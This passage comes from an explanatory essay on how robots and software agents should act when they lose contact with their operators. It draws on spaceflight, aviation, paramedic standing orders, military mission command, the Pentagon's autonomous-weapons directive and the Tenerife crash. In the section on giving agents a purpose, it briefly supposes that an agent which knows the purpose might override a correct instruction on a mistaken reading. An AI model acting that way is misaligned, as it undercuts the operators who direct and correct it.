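A robot that meets a closed door may need more than a message. The operator may have to watch live video and steer the robot for several minutes, which requires a continuous link. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *FlyKites*, extended the earlier method to provide one. At least one robot must visit the operator in every period of length Tₕ. If the last visit was at time s, the time left at time t is

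Tₕ − (t − s)

When a robot requests help, a returning messenger carries the request to the operator. Some of the other robots then stop exploring and line up as radio relays between the operator and the robot that needs help. The rest close the gap in the ring and continue exploring. The operator can also walk towards that robot so that fewer relays are needed.

Zhang and colleagues compared FlyKites with four other arrangements by simulating eight robots in a cave. They included five problems that needed human help and set the time between visits to 60 seconds.

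| Method | Average time from finding a problem to solving it | Time to finish everything |
|---|---|---|
| FlyKites | 304 seconds | 1,571 seconds |
| Explore first, then deal with the problems | 894 seconds | 1,647 seconds |
| Operator goes to each problem, with no relays | 424 seconds | 3,105 seconds |
| Relay robots must go back to exploring between problems | 426 seconds | 2,792 seconds |
| Operator stays still | Two of the five problems never solved | Never finished |

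Interrupting exploration to help a robot did not slow the whole mission. FlyKites finished slightly sooner than the method that saved all the problems for the end. But the mission took much longer when relay robots could not go straight from one problem to the next. Assembling and dismantling a chain of relay robots also takes about 131 seconds per problem on average, so a chain makes little sense for a one-sentence question that a messenger could carry.

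The hardware test was smaller. Three robots explored an office and then formed a chain, through which the operator inspected one room and had a robot push open the door of another. Both jobs were complete after 523 seconds.

### Clear goals in unclear places

The robots in all this work mostly had clear goals, such as finding a backpack, mapping a cave or opening a door. The difficulty was that they didn't know what lay ahead. The contests and simulations therefore show much more about how to ration contact with an operator than about how to interpret an ambiguous order. A robot told to "check the far tunnel" when there are two far tunnels could use the same return rules, but would still need a way to choose a tunnel or to recognise that it should ask.

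*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes an interface for directing a group of robots in everyday language. Given the command "get that robot over there to handle it", its language model prompts the user to specify which robot they mean and where "there" is. It then shows the user its interpretation and changes the robots' plan only after the user confirms. The model has no live information about the robots and cannot resolve such phrases alone, so the method depends on a user who can reply.

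*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes a way for robots to work without a continuous connection to a large language model, which many earlier systems needed. The large model works out the logic of the task, and a very small neural network learns that logic, so the robots can follow it and react to events during the mission without consulting the large model. However, if the large model misunderstood the command at the start, the robots will act on that misunderstanding.

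Underwater communication links are slow and often fail. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) argues that language models currently belong mainly on the operator's side. In many sea trials, the main bottleneck is the time people take to understand what state the robot is in, why it is behaving badly, and whether to continue, change or end the mission. A model on the surface can summarise logs and alarms, suggest causes and propose plan changes for a person to review.

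A model on the operator's side could also ask the operator about a vague command before it goes out, without using the narrow link. If the operator's map shows two tunnels that could be "the far tunnel", the model could ask which one the operator means. This would not help with the valves in the basement, because only the robot can see that there are two.

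## Fallback rules agreed before contact is lost

If the robot in the basement finds two valves and then loses its link, nobody can tell it which one to close. But the operator could have decided beforehand what the robot should do if it lost contact, even without knowing that there was a second valve. A fallback rule like this needs a trigger, a waiting time, an action and a way back to normal operation. The table compares four such rules from spaceflight, aviation and emergency medicine.

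| Who has lost contact | Trigger | Waiting time | Action | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | No command from Earth | Usually several days | Enter safe mode, then try other radio equipment | A command from Earth |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Loss of the control link | Varies with the aircraft and the phase of flight | Hold, return or land by a stored route | The pilot regains the link, or the aircraft lands |
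| Pilot flying in cloud | Radio failure | None | Follow the route and altitude that the regulations fix | Radio contact or landing |
| Paramedic | A failed call to a physician | Set by local rules | Give the treatments that local rules allow without a call | A later call, or arrival at hospital |

### Spacecraft safe mode

Most spacecraft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have a general response to faults, called safe mode. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the spacecraft stops its current command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment, and turns so that it neither overheats nor freezes. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs no precise aiming, and sets up a two-way link with Earth. This gives engineers time to find out what went wrong.

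JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's practice, typically requires this state to last for two weeks. If the spacecraft cannot meet every requirement at once, it protects its hardware first, its ability to receive commands second and its ability to transmit third. Putting receiving ahead of transmitting makes sense because engineers can still send commands to a spacecraft that has stopped transmitting, but not to one that cannot receive them.

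Under the same guide, the spacecraft should handle a fault by itself only if a response from Earth is not feasible or practical, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. People on the ground handle all other faults. They also diagnose every fault and restore normal operation, even when the spacecraft responded first.

Morgan gives an example of a fault that a spacecraft has to handle on its own. If a valve on Cassini, which orbited Saturn, had failed to close after the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth, because the signal took well over an hour to arrive.

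Two weeks is far longer than any signal needs, even from Saturn. Most of that time is for people, who may have to compare hundreds of measurements with old records before they understand a fault. Morgan adds that watching a spacecraft continuously would cost too much, so a fault may also go unnoticed for a while. The robot in the basement also has to allow for its operator's response time. A text message may get through in a minute, but if the operator needs half an hour to notice it and work out an answer, the robot needs its own rule for anything that could do harm in that time.

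### When a spacecraft hears nothing

Cassini carried a timer that counted down from a set value, usually several days, and restarted whenever a command arrived. If the timer reached zero, the spacecraft responded as if a fault was preventing it from receiving commands. It went into safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours. If no command came, it swapped some of its radio equipment, waited five to seven hours and tried another combination. After trying every combination, it switched to its spare computer and began again. JPL normally makes fault responses stop after their last step, to prevent endless loops after a false alarm, but this one kept going until a command got through.

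The silence could have come from a broken antenna on Earth, radio interference, the spacecraft pointing the wrong way or a failed receiver. The spacecraft could not tell which, so it worked through the causes it could address. A mistaken command might also have switched off the receiver. In that case, nobody on Earth could have sent a correction, and only the timer could have undone the mistake.

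The pauses had to allow for the time a signal took to travel from Cassini to Earth and back, which was about three hours according to *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011). If the engineers waited for a signal before replying, a five-hour pause left them only two hours to recognise it and send a command.

If the timer's starting value is too short, an ordinary gap between contacts triggers a needless safe mode, and if it is too long, a spacecraft with a dead receiver wastes days. According to Hayden and Tumer's *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (2005), Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite in Earth orbit, tried to transmit after five days without a command.

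### Events that cannot wait

Safe mode works because a spacecraft can usually coast without harm. Orbit insertion is an exception, because the engine has to slow the spacecraft at the right moment for the planet's gravity to capture it. A spacecraft that goes into safe mode instead will fly past the planet.

Hayden and Tumer define a critical event as one that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. JPL's fault protection normally puts the spacecraft's safety first, but during a critical event its first priority is making sure the event happens on time. If a fault response would interfere with the critical commands, the spacecraft pauses them, completes the response and then resumes them. If it cancels a routine list of commands, it leaves the restart to ground controllers.

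The reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculations about halting. If a missed burn and a failed burn would both end the mission, a burn with any chance of success is better than none. The argument weakens if the spacecraft could try again later, since stopping might then save fuel for a second attempt. Hayden and Tumer similarly distinguish "hard" critical events, whose failure is irreversible, from "soft" ones, from which a mission may recover. Overriding safe mode more readily for hard events would be reasonable.

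Some missions can avoid the problem. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which operates Earth-observing satellites, defines no critical events that require an operator to step in within a set time for the mission to succeed. A plant manager could do something similar by fitting a float switch that cuts power to the pump before the water reaches its motor. The robot could then wait for an answer about the valves.

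### Aircraft that lose their control link

An uncrewed aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air when it loses its control link, so its usual options are to circle a fixed point, fly back to base or land by a stored route. In the United States, some uncrewed aircraft that lose the link automatically change their transponder code to 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers, and then follow a pre-programmed route. The controllers cannot steer the aircraft and have to move other traffic out of its way, so they need to know its route.

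*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined how much time controllers need. Ten working controllers took part in a simulation of busy airspace east of San Francisco. In each run, an uncrewed aircraft lost its link. The controller learned its new route one or four minutes later, and the aircraft made its first turn two or four minutes after that. The route arrived automatically on the controller's screen, on a sheet of paper, or by radio from the aircraft's remote pilot.

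Thompson and colleagues suggest that controllers should have the route within two minutes, and that the aircraft should not turn for at least four minutes after that. In those six minutes, the faster of the two simulated aircraft types would cover about 33 nautical miles on its old course.

The two-minute limit is a compromise that the simulation did not test. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), the controllers rated the effect of a one-minute delay at 8.4 and of a four-minute delay at 3.7, although they found four minutes acceptable. But with the radio method, they rated the one-minute delay lower for safety. Some said it left them too little time to prepare, and they had to write down a seven-part route while other pilots waited to use the frequency.

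The evidence for four minutes before the turn is mixed. The controllers said they wanted at least that long, and their workload was slightly lower with it. But their ratings of the two intervals did not differ significantly, and they rated overall safety lower with the longer one. The best evidence is the time they took to enter the new route into the traffic system. With paper or radio, they took at least two minutes on average, so the aircraft had often turned before the controller finished. Nearly all entries were complete within seven minutes, which suggests four may be too short when the controller has to type in the route. Each run had only one aircraft without a link, and some controllers said real traffic could put them under more pressure.

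How the route arrived made a much clearer difference. The controllers rated the effectiveness of automatic delivery at 9.9 out of 10, paper at 7.2 and radio at 4. But automatic delivery still depended on someone noticing it, and one controller missed the small on-screen marker and never entered the route.

### From waivers to a common procedure

The UAS in Controlled Airspace ARC, an FAA advisory committee, had already asked for standard lost-link procedures in its *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019). It described predictability as a fundamental requirement when something goes wrong in air traffic, and recommended a set time to wait for the link to return in each phase of flight. An aircraft cruising at high altitude could wait much longer than one near an airport. The committee also proposed charted holding points for uncrewed aircraft that lose their link, away from normal arrivals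 and departures. The holding points were fairly easy to manage in military flight tests, but only a few aircraft took part, and discussions with controllers raised the problem of several aircraft needing to hold near the same airport at once.

RTCA, an aviation standards body, has since published a common procedure, DO-400. Until then, according to an engineer who worked on it and is quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the FAA had set out lost-link procedures for government aircraft one type at a time, in lengthy waivers. DO-400 covers every phase from taxiing to the end of the landing roll. It is meant to let everyone nearby know what an aircraft will do without knowing its type or operator. When the guidance came out, the FAA still had to consider it formally before it could become official.

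US rules are also still changing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the Matternet M2 delivery drone proposed flight tests to show that the pilot can regain control after losing the link. A broader rule, Part 108, would govern routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against standards agreed within the industry, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, and those standards could be a suitable place to specify lost-link behaviour. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review, four days before its legal deadline.

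### Pilots whose radio fails

Pilots of crewed aircraft have had a common procedure for much longer. A US regulation, 14 CFR 91.185, applies to pilots who lose two-way radio contact while flying under instrument rules, which allow flight in cloud. The eCFR's *IFR operations*, the online text of the regulation as of June 2026, makes it binding unless air traffic control has authorised something else. A pilot in clear weather should stay in clear weather and land as soon as practicable. A pilot in cloud has to continue, and takes the first of these routes that applies:

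1. the route that controllers assigned in the last clearance the pilot received
2. for a pilot following a controller's headings, the direct route from the point of failure to the place or airway that the controller named
3. the route that controllers said to expect later
4. the route in the flight plan

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to fly east to join an airway, and the radio fails before the aircraft gets there. The pilot could read the instruction as an order to keep flying east until given a new heading, which nobody can now give, or as a way of reaching the airway. The regulation requires the pilot to fly directly to the airway.

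The FAA has a similar rule for altitude. On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the altitude controllers assigned, the altitude they said to expect, or the minimum for instrument flight there, whichever is highest. For example, a pilot assigned 7,000 feet and not told to expect another altitude would climb to 9,000 feet where hills raise the minimum to that level, then descend to 7,000.

This differs from the value-of-information calculations because the pilot follows a regulation instead of estimating which route the controller probably wanted. According to the FAA's *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers assume the pilot is following the regulation, so both sides reach the same answer without speaking. A pilot who picked the likelier of two routes might be right 80 per cent of the time, but the controller would have to keep both routes clear. Giving up some accuracy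 can be worthwhile when other people have to plan around the agent's choice.

The regulation does not cover every situation. If a controller turned an aircraft aside to avoid traffic without naming a place or airway to head for, the second line would give the pilot no destination, and the pilot would have to judge which of the other lines applied. Pilots may also depart from the regulation in an emergency. An uncrewed aircraft on a stored route has nobody on board to make these decisions.

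The robot's operator could write a similar list for commands that fit more than one valve. The robot would close the valve whose tag number appeared in the operator's last message. If there was no number, it would close the one marked on the shutdown plan, and if the plan did not mark one, it would leave both alone. Someone upstairs who knew these rules could see from the plan that the robot was about to close the left valve, and switch off the machine that needs the cooling water so that even a wrong choice would do less damage.

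### Paramedics' standing orders

Paramedics in many countries work under a physician's authority, but the physician is rarely present. Written standing orders let them give certain treatments without calling first. A typical example is shocking a heart in cardiac arrest, because every minute of delay lowers the chance of survival and a monitor shows clearly when a shock is appropriate. Many services require a call for less clear or riskier decisions, such as giving an unusual dose of a drug. The treatments allowed without a call vary between services.

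Standing orders limit the damage from a failed call because they let paramedics give the most urgent treatments without one. For other treatments, the service has to decide in advance what paramedics may do when a call fails. A permissive rule lets them give some treatments that would normally need approval, if the patient meets written criteria. A strict rule limits them to the standing orders on the way to hospital. The strict rule does little harm in a city, where a physician may be five minutes away. In a remote area with an hour's drive ahead, withholding treatment may be more dangerous than giving it without approval.

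It is hard to tell from patient records whether calling a physician improves outcomes. Paramedics tend to call about difficult cases, so patients treated after a call may do worse even if the advice was good. A fair comparison would need similar patients treated by crews with and without a duty to call.

### How fallbacks fail

The four rules protect against different dangers. A spacecraft in deep space has no traffic nearby, so its fallback mainly has to keep the spacecraft safe. An aircraft has to keep flying among other aircraft, so its fallback also has to be predictable. For a paramedic with a patient in cardiac arrest, doing nothing is the most dangerous choice, so the rule has to authorise action.

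JPL considers a fallback state safe only if entering it by mistake would not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. During critical events this is a goal, not a requirement, because stopping at the wrong moment can cause the loss of either.

The NEAR spacecraft's fallback rules failed on its way to the asteroid Eros. Hayden and Tumer report that when NEAR began the burn that should have prepared it to enter orbit, the engine's normal start-up produced a sideways acceleration above a safety limit, so the fault protection software aborted the burn. Engineers had set the limit too low for that spacecraft. The abort script was also missing a command, so the spacecraft began to tumble, and its thrusters fired thousands of times and wasted fuel. NEAR entered orbit around Eros in February 2000, about a year late.

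JPL's guide calls for two independent detections before a drastic response if a faulty sensor could set it off. Such a check might have saved Mars Polar Lander, whose computer shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface because a sensor in the landing gear wrongly indicated touchdown. Hayden and Tumer point out that checking the altimeter could have prevented the shutdown. A second accelerometer would not have helped NEAR, because the acceleration was real and the limit was wrong, so both sensors would have given the same reading. The error in the abort script also suggests that, because a fallback seldom runs, mistakes in it can stay hidden until someone needs it. Engineers should therefore rehearse a fallback as thoroughly as the main task.

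Other failures come from situations nobody planned for. JPL's minimum standard assumes only one fault at a time, and it does not require fault protection to cover operator errors or, usually, design mistakes. A contest robot whose way back is blocked and a street full of halted Waymo cars are also situations nobody planned for.

A rule for the basement could have the robot wait ten minutes for the link to return, then close the valve marked on the shutdown plan if the water has reached a certain line on the wall. If the water is below the line, the robot would leave both valves alone and drive back towards the stairs until it regained contact. This rule works if the tags are legible and the plan is up to date. If someone has swapped the tags, following the rule will lead the robot to close the wrong valve, unless it also knows that the operator wanted to stop the flooding and keep the machine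 upstairs running.

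## Acting on a commander's intent

If someone has swapped the tags on the two valves, a robot that knows why the operator wants one closed can discover the mistake by giving the valve marked on the plan a quarter turn and watching the water. If the flow into the basement doesn't slow, the robot probably has the wrong valve. Only the operator can say which valve the command meant, but the robot doesn't need a radio to investigate which one stops the water.

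Armies have an equivalent approach called mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when its forces were too large and too spread out for one general to direct by messages carried on horseback. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, quotes the army's 1905 field regulations, which advised commanders to stress the objective and leave the means open, rather than give detailed instructions, when the situation might change before an order arrived.

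### Task, purpose and limits

The manual defines commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the conditions the commander wants when it ends. It should let subordinates achieve that result without further orders, even when the plan fails. It should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph.

A US operation order has five paragraphs, and other NATO armies use much the same form. The second, the mission, states the task and the immediate reason for it. The third, on execution, contains the commander's intent, which gives the wider purpose, and the coordinating instructions, which include many of the constraints, such as timings and rules on opening fire. Subordinates should also understand the intent of the commander two levels up, so that a lieutenant whose captain's order no longer makes sense can work from what the battalion commander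 wanted.

Subordinates acting on a commander's intent have limited freedom. Commanders keep some decisions for themselves and control subordinates more tightly in a river crossing, where several units have to act together, than in a pursuit. Pilots whose radios fail follow fixed rules for a similar reason.

### One order, with and without its purpose

Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "Secure the bridge at the mill by 0500", and then the platoon's radio fails. The mill has two bridges, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians. The table compares what the lieutenant can work out from the order as given with what the lieutenant could work out if it had added "so that the brigade's supply trucks can cross at dawn".

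| Question at the mill | Task alone | Task and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge? | Could be either | The road bridge, because trucks cannot use the other |
| Is it enough to hold the hill above the bridge? | Unclear | Yes, if that keeps the enemy from stopping the trucks |
| What if the enemy has already destroyed the road bridge? | The task is impossible, so halt and try to report | Look for another crossing that will carry trucks |
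| How many casualties is the bridge worth? | Unknown | Still unknown |
| May the platoon use a ford in the next unit's area? | The question does not arise | The question arises, and the purpose does not answer it |

A different purpose would change the answers. If the brigade wanted to stop the enemy from retreating across the river, both bridges would matter, and a destroyed bridge would help.

The last row shows a drawback of stating the purpose. A lieutenant who knows the purpose has more ways to succeed, and some of them may break rules that would never have been relevant to the task alone. An order that gives a purpose therefore needs to state its constraints more carefully, for example that the platoon must stay south of the railway because another unit's guns will be firing north of it.

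### The wrong guns at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops captured several small forts that held British guns on a ridge near Balaclava. Lord Raglan, the British commander, was watching from high ground and believed the Russians were removing the guns. He sent Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, a written order to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lucan was in the valley below, where the ground hid the captured guns. The guns he could see belonged to a Russian battery more than a mile away at the far end of the valley, with more Russian artillery on the slopes at either side.

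The order did not identify the guns or the front. It did give a purpose, to stop the enemy carrying away the guns, which fits the captured guns better because nobody was removing the battery in the valley. An earlier order to take any opportunity to recover the heights also pointed to the captured guns, and Raglan later blamed Lucan for not reading the two orders together. But Lucan could not see anyone removing guns, so he could not tell from the purpose which ones Raglan meant. Raglan wrote as if Lucan shared his view of the battlefield, and naming the heights would have prevented the mistake.

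Sending a rider up to the high ground to ask Raglan, and waiting for his return, might have taken Lucan half an hour. The Russians could have removed the guns in that time, but losing a few guns mattered much less than losing a cavalry brigade, so Lucan should have asked, or at least waited. However, the order ended with the word "Immediate", and other officers already mocked him for being too cautious.

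Lucan did question Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order. By Lucan's account, Nolan pointed and said that the enemy and the guns were there. Lucan took this to mean the battery at the end of the valley. About 670 men of the Light Brigade charged it, and about 110 died. Questioning Nolan took almost no effort, but his answer was no clearer than the order, and Lucan treated it as final.

Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame among Raglan, Lucan, Nolan and General Airey, who wrote the order down. Nolan may have misunderstood the order, or pointed carelessly because he was angry. As the charge began, he rode across the front of the brigade, and a shell splinter killed him before he could explain. Alexander Kinglake, an early historian of the war, thought Nolan was trying to turn the brigade towards the ridge, but others think he was only urging the brigade on.

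### "If practicable" at Gettysburg

On the afternoon of 1 July 1863, Confederate troops drove part of the Union army through the town of Gettysburg and onto Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, sent a spoken order to Richard Ewell, whose corps was in the town. In his report the following January, Lee wrote that he had told Ewell to take the hill if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Walter Taylor, the staff officer who carried the message, remembered a more encouraging order, in which Lee thought the retreating troops needed only a push and wanted Ewell to give it if possible.

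Ewell knew what Lee wanted and could see why, but he did not know how much risk Lee would accept. As with closing a valve, the chance of success needed to justify an attack depended on how the harm from failure compared with the gain from success. If Lee thought the harm and the gain were equal, Ewell should have attacked at any chance above 50 per cent. If Lee thought the harm was three times the gain, the threshold was 75 per cent. The word "practicable" is consistent with either threshold, but the warning about a general engagement suggests the higher one. Ewell could judge the chance of success better than Lee could, but only Lee could say how much a failure would harm the army.

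Lee was only a mile or two away, so a messenger could reach him quickly. Even a short delay mattered, though, because only about three hours of daylight remained and the Union troops were preparing their defences. Two of Ewell's division commanders were willing to attack if other troops supported them, and Ewell sent an officer to ask Lee for that support. Lee replied that he had none to give, and that he still wanted the hill if possible. Ewell now knew what forces he would have, but not how much risk to take with them.

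Ewell also had reports of Union troops approaching from another direction and sent men to guard against them. He waited for his third division, which arrived around dusk, and did not attack the hill that day. By morning the Union position was much stronger, and Confederate attacks on it over the next two days failed.

Several Confederate officers later blamed Ewell and claimed that Stonewall Jackson, who had led the corps until his death in May, would have taken the hill. Edwin Coddington, in *The Gettysburg Campaign* (1968), held Lee responsible and argued that the chance of success fell quickly after the first hour. Historians still disagree about whether an attack could have worked. Jackson might also have failed, but he had served under Lee for about a year and had learned to read his polite, conditional orders, whereas Ewell had reported directly to Lee for only about a month.

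### How far armies practise it

Other armies took the model of acting on a commander's intent from the German army, which may not have practised it very consistently. Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions of the Second World War, found that independent action was the exception in small-scale fighting. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5 per cent. Initiative could also be dangerous. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles of Prussia attacked early without authorisation and might have lost the battle if a second Prussian army had arrived an hour later.

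The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subordinate who chooses the method is still following the order. Departures matter only when an order no longer fits, which may not happen often. Sigg's explanation is also relevant to agents with poor links, because he found that better communications, and commanders who stayed near the front, allowed closer supervision. If armies rely on initiative mainly when supervision is difficult, its rarity in those divisions is little evidence of how well it works when contact fails. That rarity does leave less experience to learn from than the doctrine's reputation suggests.

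Mission command also depends on training and trust, which take years to build. NATO's main doctrine, AJP-01, makes the commander's trust the chief factor in how much autonomy a subordinate gets. Many soldiers doubt that they have that trust. In *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, who led the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, acknowledged that many found the idea "confusing or insincere". Niklas Nilsson (2020) found that Swedish company commanders worked with little tolerance for failure. His 2025 study with Søren Sjøgren found that senior NATO officers interpreted the same written doctrine differently.

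Under the U.S. Army manual, commanders should vary how much freedom they give subordinates, tightening control when trust, training or shared understanding is weak, or when the legal and ethical position is unclear. This answers part of the objection, but a commander has to judge these conditions before contact fails, because nobody can tighten control afterwards.

Critics also say mission command gives commanders an excuse to be vague. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* argues that the army's earlier doctrine failed partly because it was too vague, so senior leaders still expected to keep control while their subordinates expected more freedom. Vague orders also make it easy for commanders to shift blame. A commander who orders an attack "if practicable" can blame a subordinate for misjudging the conditions if the attack fails, or for ignoring the commander's wishes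 if nobody attacks.

Under the manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they have a duty to issue adequate intent. That settles who is at fault afterwards but does little to help someone in Ewell's position. Commanders do better to check beforehand whether a subordinate has understood. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William Sherman, who commanded Union forces in the West, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked for his plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April, restating the aim and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. If Sherman had misread the letter, Grant would have had time to correct him before the campaign began in May.

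### Weapons that lose contact

Soldiers who lose contact may have to rely more on their own judgement, but US policy has tended to allow weapons less discretion in that situation. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in force until January 2023 explicitly required that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already chosen.

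The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. The problem now falls under a broader rule, which requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon with no link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the older version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that that version required a limit on time but not on area.

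The definitions also keep much of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If designers intend it to choose its own targets once the link fails, it has an autonomous mode. It then generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions mainly for defensive systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. The directive therefore makes such a weapon difficult to approve but doesn't forbid it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also stresses that there is no ban, and says these weapons would be useful when communications are jammed or broken.

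The directive treats commander's intent as a limit on the use of force. Force that causes more collateral damage than the intent allows counts as an unintended engagement. A lieutenant can also use the same intent as a reason to do something nobody ordered.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's directive allows a "specific target group" but does not define how tightly bound the group must be, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. A platoon sent to keep those tanks out of a town would probably go after any that were still heading there. To do the same, the drones would have to decide which tanks still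 belonged to the group, which comes close to selecting targets. If they have no communications link to their operators, breaking off the attack is the safer reading of the directive.

Treating machines more strictly is reasonable, because the army's case for initiative rests on competence and trust that soldiers build through shared experience. Trust in a machine-learning system is harder to carry over from one version to the next. Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

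The policy may change again. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In late September, Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's senior-level review as a requirement.

### Giving a purpose to other agents

The directive does not apply to unarmed robots or to software that isn't part of a weapon, so their developers can let them act on a stated purpose if it helps. The evidence that it helps is indirect. In experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Gulati and colleagues, agents did much worse on some tasks when the goal was unclear or missing, but the goal was part of the task itself, such as what to produce. To test commander's intent, researchers would have to give agents the same complete task with and without the reason for it, then change the situation so that the task no longer served its purpose.

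Knowing the purpose could also encourage an agent to override a correct instruction. German doctrine expected officers to depart from orders that no longer fitted the situation, but a software agent that does so may have misunderstood the situation, as Lucan did, and may act on its mistake much faster than an officer would.

A useful statement of intent for the robot in the basement would fit in one text message: "Stop the water reaching the pump motor. Keep cooling water flowing to the machine upstairs. If you can't do both, save the machine." The last sentence ranks the two possible losses, and Ewell had no such ranking. If the robot gives each valve a quarter turn and still cannot tell which one feeds the machine, it should leave both open and let the motor flood.

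## Read-back, notice of intended action, and queues for human attention

The earlier examples gave each question a fixed penalty, such as 3 or 5. In practice, the penalty depends on how the agent and its principal have agreed to communicate. An agent that repeats its orders back, or announces a plan and goes ahead unless someone objects, takes less of the principal's time than one that waits for an answer. When many agents share one person's attention, the penalty for a question can be far higher than it seems to the agent asking it.

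### Repeating the order back

In closed-loop communication, a sender gives an order to a named person, who repeats it back, and the sender confirms or corrects it. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a study of training in animal resuscitation, traces the method to the armed forces and aviation. Pilots call repeating the order a read-back.

Unlike a question, a read-back can reveal that the agent has misread a command without noticing. Suppose the robot in the basement misreads one command in 20 in this way, each mistake turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 30, and the operator catches three-quarters of the mistakes on hearing them back. A read-back is then worth 0.05 × 0.75 × 40, or 1.5 per command. That easily justifies speaking a sentence across a room, but perhaps not sending a text message that needs three attempts to get through.

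To test whether closed-loop communication also saves time, Abd El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 resuscitations at a children's trauma centre. Team leaders gave 387 spoken orders, and staff closed the loop on only 101. At any given moment, staff were 3.6 times as likely to complete an outstanding order if they had closed the loop on it. But the study was not randomized, and teams may close the loop more often on simple or urgent tasks, which would explain part of the difference.

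In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams closed the loop on 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The researchers began the study after an incomplete spoken order led a team to give O-positive blood to a young woman with O-negative blood, a mismatch that can endanger later pregnancies. No similar accident occurred during data collection, so the study cannot show how much harm the open loops caused.

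*The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* compared trauma teams in real emergencies and in simulations. Closed-loop communication made up a small share of what people said, and an even smaller share in the real emergencies. Staff confirmed orders very often, but mostly with "yes" or "OK", so the leader could tell that someone had heard something but not what they had heard.

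### "We are now at take-off"

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 stood at the end of the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in fog that hid it from the control tower. A Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The KLM crew needed separate permissions for their route and for takeoff, and the controller gave them only the first.

The first officer read back the route and added, according to a transcript in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, "We are now (at take-off)". This could mean that the aircraft was in position or that it was already taking off. *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, a summary of the accident, explains that he had realised the take-off was beginning. The controller apparently understood that the aircraft was in position, and answered, "O.K..... Stand by for take-off, I will call you."

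A squeal on the radio began 1.2 seconds into that answer and lasted until just after it ended. The Pan Am crew, alarmed by what they had heard, were transmitting at the same time to say they were still on the runway. So the KLM crew probably heard "OK" clearly and the rest badly. The two planes collided, killing all 248 people on the KLM plane and 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am plane.

In *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation identified the KLM captain's actions as the fundamental cause of the crash. The captain took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, and did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway. When his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, he insisted that it had. The Aviation Safety Network describes largely the same events, but its probable cause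 puts more weight on a misunderstanding between the tower and the aircraft, which arose because both used ordinary terms.

The crew read back the route accurately, but this could not reveal the captain's mistake, which concerned a permission the controller had never given. The phrase they added might have revealed it, but was ambiguous. The controller's "OK" fit both meanings, and the aircraft was already moving when the correction followed.

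Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. At other times, pilots and controllers say "departure". A reserved word helps even when neither side suspects a misunderstanding.

### What a read-back can catch

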